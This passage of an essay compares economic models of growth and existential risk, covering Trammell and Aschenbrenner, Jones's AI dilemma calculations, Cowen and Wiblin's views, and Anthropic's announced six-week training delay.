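| Exactly 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/time | None |
| Above 1 | Falls exponentially | Above zero |

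The logarithmic scale from the happiness research corresponds to an η of exactly 1, at which catastrophe is still eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics. The possibility of long-term survival therefore depends on a number that economists can't measure very precisely.

In their example, technology grows at 2 per cent a year, the present hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, α is 1 and β is 2. The hazard begins to fall in about 25 years, and civilisation has a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

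This is a modest benefit for such a large jump. The six-month lead from a permanent 1 per cent gain in output would raise the chance of survival by only 0.03 percentage points. Halving the risk of catastrophe for a single year would raise it by about as much. If growth deserves priority, it must be mostly because it makes people richer.

The safe path is also less comfortable than Cowen's picture of growth suggests. With these figures, consumption eventually grows at only 0.8 per cent a year even though technology grows at 2 per cent, because society gives up an ever larger share of its potential output for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model, in which growth helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner, is not an argument against regulating dangerous technology.

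### When faster growth raises the risk

Growth can be dangerous if safety improves over time at a rate that doesn't depend on growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides (2025) give an example in which the hazard is proportional to technology, but safety measures divide it by the square of time. The total risk is finite and civilisation may survive if technology grows slightly slower than linearly, but catastrophe becomes certain if it grows slightly faster than linearly. Wiblin has the same kind of fear about institutions, since he thinks technology can speed up without making people any wiser.

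Faster growth can also be dangerous if the risk comes from making new discoveries, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys civilisation. Drawing faster brings the black ball sooner but doesn't change the chance of eventually drawing it, which only stopping would lower.

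The model includes this risk by multiplying the hazard by *s*^ζ. If safety policy is fixed, faster progress lowers the total risk when ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged when ζ is 1, and raises it when ζ is above 1. An exponent above 1 means that several experiments are more dangerous when run together than one after another, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from the first.

Once society is paying for safety, faster growth can lower the risk for a wider range of ζ, up to 1 + β/(η − 1). This is partly because one precaution, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, can protect against several experiments at once. Safety equipment that every laboratory must buy separately doesn't have this advantage, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates the effect.

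Both kinds of risk exist. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), suspected that risk would fall sharply if growth stopped, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Trammell disagreed. He guessed that existing dangers such as nuclear stockpiles account for about 80 per cent of the risk at any given moment, and current research for the other 20 per cent.

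With his guess, we can return to Wiblin's question about 4 and 8 per cent growth. Suppose the split is 80 to 20 when technology grows at 2 per cent a year, the risk from new research rises with the square of the growth rate, and safety policy stays the same. The table shows the total risk of achieving a given amount of progress, relative to the risk at 2 per cent growth.

| Growth rate | Risk from existing technology | Risk from new research | Total |
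|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| 2% | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 4% | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 8% | 20 | 80 | 100 |

On these assumptions, 4 per cent is the safest rate, and going from 4 to 8 per cent raises the total risk by a quarter. If the initial split were 20 to 80, the safest rate would be 1 per cent. The 2025 version of the model reaches a similar general conclusion. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate may be finite when risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. In their abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say the safest rate "may easily be high".

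### Would richer societies really buy safety?

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objects that the model "is assuming away approximately all of the problem" by treating safety policy as if the whole world were making one sensible decision. He points out that nobody would own nuclear weapons in such a world. Real governments bear only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe, politicians think about their terms of office, and countries build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals, a fear that becoming richer doesn't remove.

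Suppose the planner counts only a twentieth of the loss from a catastrophe, as a country with a twentieth of the world's people might. A rough calculation with the model's own figures suggests that this planner would start spending on safety about a century later than one who counts the whole loss, when the hazard has passed 1 per cent a year. The chance of long-term survival would fall from 65 per cent to about 3 per cent. Jumping ahead by ten years would raise that 3 per cent by only about 0.03 percentage points, while persuading the planner to count the whole loss would make survival about twenty times as likely.

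Even this assessment may be too favourable to the model, because the model assumes that a selfish country spends too little on safety but doesn't spend its new wealth on an arms race. The Soviet example suggests that some countries would.

Other work suggests that safety spending is too low. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should do much more even if they care only about people alive today. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find that a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to prevent it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy failure could reverse their result, but only if it were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. Shulman's examples suggest that policy failure might be that severe and lasting.

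When Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours asked whether spending on safety might therefore do much more good than raising growth, Aschenbrenner said that this "could definitely be the case". He added that safety spending may bring only a temporary benefit, while even one year of slightly faster growth makes people permanently richer, and so more willing to pay for safety.

Thorstad had a different objection to the first version. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) explains that the hazard in that model rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. According to Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper (2023), Thorstad thinks the worst risks come from new technology, not from how much people consume. Later versions largely fix this by making the hazard depend directly on technology. They still assume that giving up consumption can always offset the added danger, which seems plausible for pandemics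 but less so for a weapon that one person could build.

Ben Snodin and Alex Holness-Tofts reviewed the first version in *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* and concluded that it shouldn't change people's views much. That still seems about right for the claim that growth leads to safety. The point about stagnation is stronger, because it requires only that existing technology is dangerous and stays that way.

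### How far the model supports each man

The model supports Cowen's view that stopping growth is not a safe choice, and describes how growth could make civilisation more stable. It also supports Wiblin's preference for targeted work. Its main result is about speeding up all technology evenly, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that it may well do more good to promote vaccines and discourage work that makes pathogens easier to engineer.

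Cowen had already accepted much of this in 2018. When Wiblin asked whether people should work on technologies that particularly reduce the risk of catastrophe, he said "absolutely". He also saw that such technologies can be hard to pick. Better batteries, for instance, would help green energy but might also let someone carry a far more destructive weapon.

The model fits less well with Cowen's pessimism. In the model, civilisation becomes safe through ever stricter control of dangerous technology, but Cowen doubted that such control would work for long. He also expected the world to end before growth reached its limits. If catastrophe is certain, faster growth can make life better in the meantime, but it can't improve the chance of surviving indefinitely.

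Cowen would face another problem even if he were more hopeful. Survival is possible in the model only if η is above 1, but then welfare has a ceiling, so further growth eventually adds almost nothing. Over long horizons, such a plateau favours Wiblin's priority. If η is 1 or less, welfare can keep rising as Cowen hopes, but catastrophe is certain. Cowen could reply that creativity and discovery have no ceiling. But a planner who valued them that highly would be more reluctant to give up output for safety, and the risk might never fall far enough to allow survival.

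## What does the argument imply for artificial intelligence?

Artificial intelligence came up only in passing in Cowen and Wiblin's 2018 Conversations with Tyler interview, when they discussed growth, surveillance and space. They did not debate whether it could cause human extinction. Wiblin's list of ways humanity might end included nuclear war, other great-power wars, climate change and cheap, powerful weapons. He then added a totalitarian world order that technology keeps in power.

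### What they said in 2018

Cowen thought growth comes in spurts. Fossil fuels and machines had produced one, which faded once cars and planes had little room left to improve. He expected the internet and AI to produce the next spurt, with "explosive growth" and then another slowdown, but thought these technologies were "not quite here yet".

Cowen was more worried about surveillance. Wiblin suggested that it might be the most important technology from Cowen's point of view, because it could stop small groups from using portable weapons. Cowen agreed that it may have prevented attacks after 9/11. But he thought it also corrupts rulers and makes power more worth seizing, so China might have less public unrest but a less stable leadership. He called surveillance and AI, including software that recognises faces and ways of walking, one of the two or three biggest issues facing the world. Wiblin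 feared that a regime using surveillance might be too stable and lock in bad values permanently, which Cowen said was one of his big worries too.

Neither man expected climate change to end civilisation. Cowen thought its biggest costs would come from foolish responses to it.

Human-level machines came up only because Wiblin thought they could travel to other stars more easily than people. He saw some chance that computers would be as smart as humans within a couple of hundred years, and perhaps conscious. Cowen replied that AI was producing "very powerful cash registers", which were wonderful but not self-aware, and he suspected that consciousness needs biological material. A machine doesn't have to feel anything to design a weapon, so whether Cowen is right about consciousness has little to do with how dangerous AI could be.

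Two of Cowen's remarks about other technologies are more relevant to AI now. He said people should be "deeply agnostic" about genetic engineering, but he thought that if civilisation was already on a reasonably good path, an event possibly more important than nuclear weapons should probably make us "more worried than cheering". When Wiblin asked whether it would matter who first developed the century's most important technology, Cowen said there was a very good chance it would. He added, with cyber weapons in mind, that he wasn't sure he always wanted the United States to be ahead.

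### Cowen's case for going ahead

By December 2022, when Cowen gave a talk on effective altruism at the University of St Andrews, he wanted the United States to be ahead in AI. He said he could see the case for stopping AI if a magic wand could stop it everywhere. Since no such wand exists, he thought the real choice was whether America or China would be first. He also doubted that alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would remove the danger, because even if it worked for 97 per cent of systems, the other 3 per cent could do terrible harm. He remained much more worried about nuclear war than about AI.

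Cowen set out his position more fully in a Marginal Revolution post in March 2023, reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen 2023). He argued that nobody could foresee the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels at the start, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He supported work on alignment and had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, but he concluded that "we should take the plunge".

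The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He accused Cowen of arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagined a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We could list a hundred things the aliens might want, but that would not make the chance that they kill us 1 per cent. He put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent and asked Cowen for his own estimate.

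Alexander is right that ignorance can't show that a risk is small. In 2018 Cowen was also willing to estimate something equally uncertain, giving a nuclear exchange a 5 per cent chance within 30 years. And if nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of AI, it is hard to see how Cowen can know that the good will "considerably outweigh the bad".

But Cowen had another argument, which Alexander mostly didn't address. He thought that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, so there was no "ongoing stasis" to choose. This is his 2018 point about not slamming on the brakes, and it explains why he was more worried than enthusiastic about genetic engineering but ready to go ahead with AI. In 2018, he was comparing a new technology with a fairly good status quo, and by 2023 he no longer thought that status quo was available. Whether he is right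 depends on whether governments or companies could slow AI, which is a more practical question than whether anyone can predict its effects.

Cowen has since become firmer about this. In March 2026, he wrote in The Free Press that governments might be tempted to slow AI but America's enemies would not. In August, when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, Cowen answered, "Not much." He thought some AI companies might go bankrupt but the technology would keep growing, as the internet did after the dot-com crash.

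Cowen also told Jon Baskin of *The Point* that he had never been convinced that AI would destroy the world. He has challenged people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026) answers in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that the worriers he knows have mostly given bullish advice, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia. They expect AI to transform the economy and also see some chance that it kills everyone, but only the first belief helps an investor much. That seems a good answer, since nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will end.

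### How much growth?

Cowen no longer thinks of AI as a cash register. In April 2025, he wrote on Marginal Revolution that OpenAI's model o3 already counted as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, an AI as capable as a person at most mental work. Yet he expects less growth from AI than he suggested in 2018, when he spoke of an explosive spurt. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2025 that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reproduces the description of a later keynote with the same forecast, a rise from about 2 to 2.5 per cent, with "human bottlenecks" limiting the gain.

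The description also calls AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis, which recalls his 2018 warning that slow growth would leave America unable to pay its debts. Fortune (2026) reports that he expects most jobs to change but no mass unemployment, and that he thinks elite lawyers and consultants will be among those who lose most.

The economist Charles Jones, whose work with Klenow on GDP and welfare Cowen had cited, compares the bottlenecks to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. If AI does most tasks almost for free, the tasks people still do will hold back the rest. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws the cautious conclusion in its title from his argument. But in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article, Jones (2026) adds that growth could exceed 5 per cent a year if AI eventually automates nearly every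 weak link.

Growiec (2026), in *Economics of Transformative AI*, describes the same possibility by dividing production into "hardware", which does physical work, and "software", which supplies the instructions. Machines have long added to the hardware, but only people could supply the software until computers could run programs. If AI can supply all of it, adding computers increases both inputs, and the number of people need no longer limit growth.

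Cowen thinks a society is plainly better off than another if it is at least three times as rich. If two societies start equally rich and one grows at 2 per cent a year, the other would take about 225 years to become three times as rich by growing at 2.5 per cent, or 38 years at 5 per cent. Even 225 years fits within his 700- or 800-year horizon, but by his own forecast, AI is a much weaker example of the compounding growth he celebrates in his book.

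### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go safely. It thought that companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, that the risks were serious, and that few people were working to reduce them. Wiblin gave that last reason in 2018 for preferring to prevent war. His worry that institutions develop more slowly than technology also applies to AI.

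The timescale has changed most. In 2018 Wiblin spoke of some chance within a couple of hundred years, which didn't rule out 2030 but hardly suggested it. Someone who expects AGI within a few years, and thinks it could kill everyone, has reason to work on it even if they care only about people alive today, so arguments about stars and millions of years matter less if the danger is this close. The 2025 announcement gives the organisation's position, though, and not everyone there may agree with all of it.

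### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in 2024, turns the disagreement into a calculation. In its simplest version, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but carries a yearly chance *h* of killing everyone. Society decides how long to use it. When society stops, the danger ends and consumption stays where it is. Each extra year makes everyone richer but risks losing everything, so the best time to stop is when:

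*u*(*c*) / [*c* × *u*′(*c*)] = *g* / *h*

Here *u*(*c*) is the welfare from consumption *c*, and *u*′(*c*) is the welfare from a little more consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets it at about 6 for Americans today, based on what people pay to avoid small risks of death. It rises as people get richer and extra money matters less to them.

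Suppose that AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year. Society should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. On the logarithmic scale, where η is 1, the value of life rises by 1 each time consumption grows by a factor of about 2.7, which takes 10 years. Going from 6 to 10 therefore takes 40 years. Over that time the chance of extinction is 33 per cent, and people end up 55 times as rich if they survive.

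The table applies the formula to other values of η. Jones uses 1, 2 and 3, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 in their example.

| η | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.25 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

The results are extremely sensitive to η, and they also change abruptly with the risk. If the risk is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, *g*/*h* is only 5, and society should never use AI, whatever η is.

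The same formula gives a rough test of Cowen's forecast. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, making everyone 6 per cent richer forever justifies about a 1 per cent risk of extinction. If AI adds half a percentage point to growth, it justifies a yearly risk of at most about 0.08 per cent, or one in 1,200. If it adds three points, as in Jones's optimistic case, the limit is 0.5 per cent. So Cowen's modest forecast makes it harder to justify taking much risk for the sake of growth. His position holds only if the risk is very small or if he is right that stopping isn't possible.

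Growiec and Prettner reach a similar result in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which compares outcomes of AI ranging from extinction to abundance. Their θ is the η of the Ramsey formula. When θ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, so a planner will accept very little risk of extinction in return for faster growth. With Jones's numbers, where θ is 2 and welfare today is 6 units, even infinite consumption raises welfare only to 7. A planner would therefore accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get infinite consumption rather than stay at today's level forever. If the economy would otherwise keep growing at 2 per cent a year, and the planner discounts later years by 2 per cent a year, the limit falls to about 7 per cent. In some of Growiec and Prettner's cases, the planner would prefer never to develop transformative AI.

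Jones found that a higher risk is acceptable if AI cures diseases, because the value of the lives saved doesn't fade as people get richer. Suppose that half of the 2 per cent discount in the last example reflects a person's yearly chance of dying, and that AI halves that chance. The acceptable risk then rises from 7 per cent to about 30 per cent. But this calculation counts only people alive now. Cowen and Wiblin give future people full weight, and extinction would prevent all of those lives too. Medical progress should therefore give Cowen and Wiblin a much weaker reason to accept the risk.

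In his 2025 paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones considers how much safety is worth if AI goes ahead. He compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to deal with a roughly 0.3 per cent risk of death. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year. In most versions of his full model, the best amount to spend is at least 1 per cent of GDP, even if people care nothing about future generations.

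For the United States, 1 per cent of GDP is about $300 billion a year. The result depends on whether money can reduce the risk, and Cowen's doubt about work on nuclear weapons applies to AI too. That doubt is a good reason not to spend $300 billion next year, but a poor reason to keep world spending at or below its current level.

### If stopping is dangerous too

In Jones's simplest model, society becomes perfectly safe as soon as it stops using AI. But in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, halting technological progress is dangerous because existing technology can also cause a catastrophe. Cowen likewise wrote in a 2023 essay that AI could help with other existential risks.

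This can change the answer considerably. If the world faces a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction from other causes, as Stern assumed, and advanced AI would remove it, then giving up AI for a century would carry an extinction risk of about 9.5 per cent. A planner who cared only about surviving the century would therefore accept an AI risk of up to 9.5 per cent, but would still refuse Alexander's 33 per cent.

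Delaying AI is much easier to justify than giving it up. A one-year delay adds only 0.1 percentage points of other risk, so it is worthwhile if a year of safety work lowers the risk from AI by more than that. The comparison would change if AI gave many more people the means to cause a catastrophe, such as by helping someone design a virus deadlier than Ebola that shows no symptoms for three months. Cowen feared this kind of cheap, portable destructive power most in 2018, and developing AI faster could bring it sooner.

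### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced such a delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and smaller-scale research would continue. Jones has been on leave from Stanford since June to work for Anthropic, though he had finished his 2026 article before the company approached him.

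As a rough estimate from the figures above, if AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth, a six-week delay would leave people about 0.06 per cent poorer, which is as bad as a one-in-10,000 risk of extinction. The delay also means six more weeks of Stern's background risk, which adds about as much again. It is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one in 5,000. For someone who puts the total risk from AI at 1 per cent, that means removing about a fiftieth of it.

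The calculation assumes the whole world loses six weeks, which is very unlikely. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which studies how quickly AI might advance, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The loss is therefore much smaller than the calculation suggests, but the world would also benefit much less from extra time to prepare. Most of the benefit would have to come from making Anthropic's own model safer.

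Earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, although Amodei had called for a slowdown.

Cowen would probably object that a company that waits loses ground to less careful rivals. Amodei's answer is to ask for laws as well. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Amodei's five-part plan for legislation, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the plan's principles a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. An American law could bind Anthropic's competitors at home, which a voluntary pause can't do, but it would not bind China. Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does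 their job.
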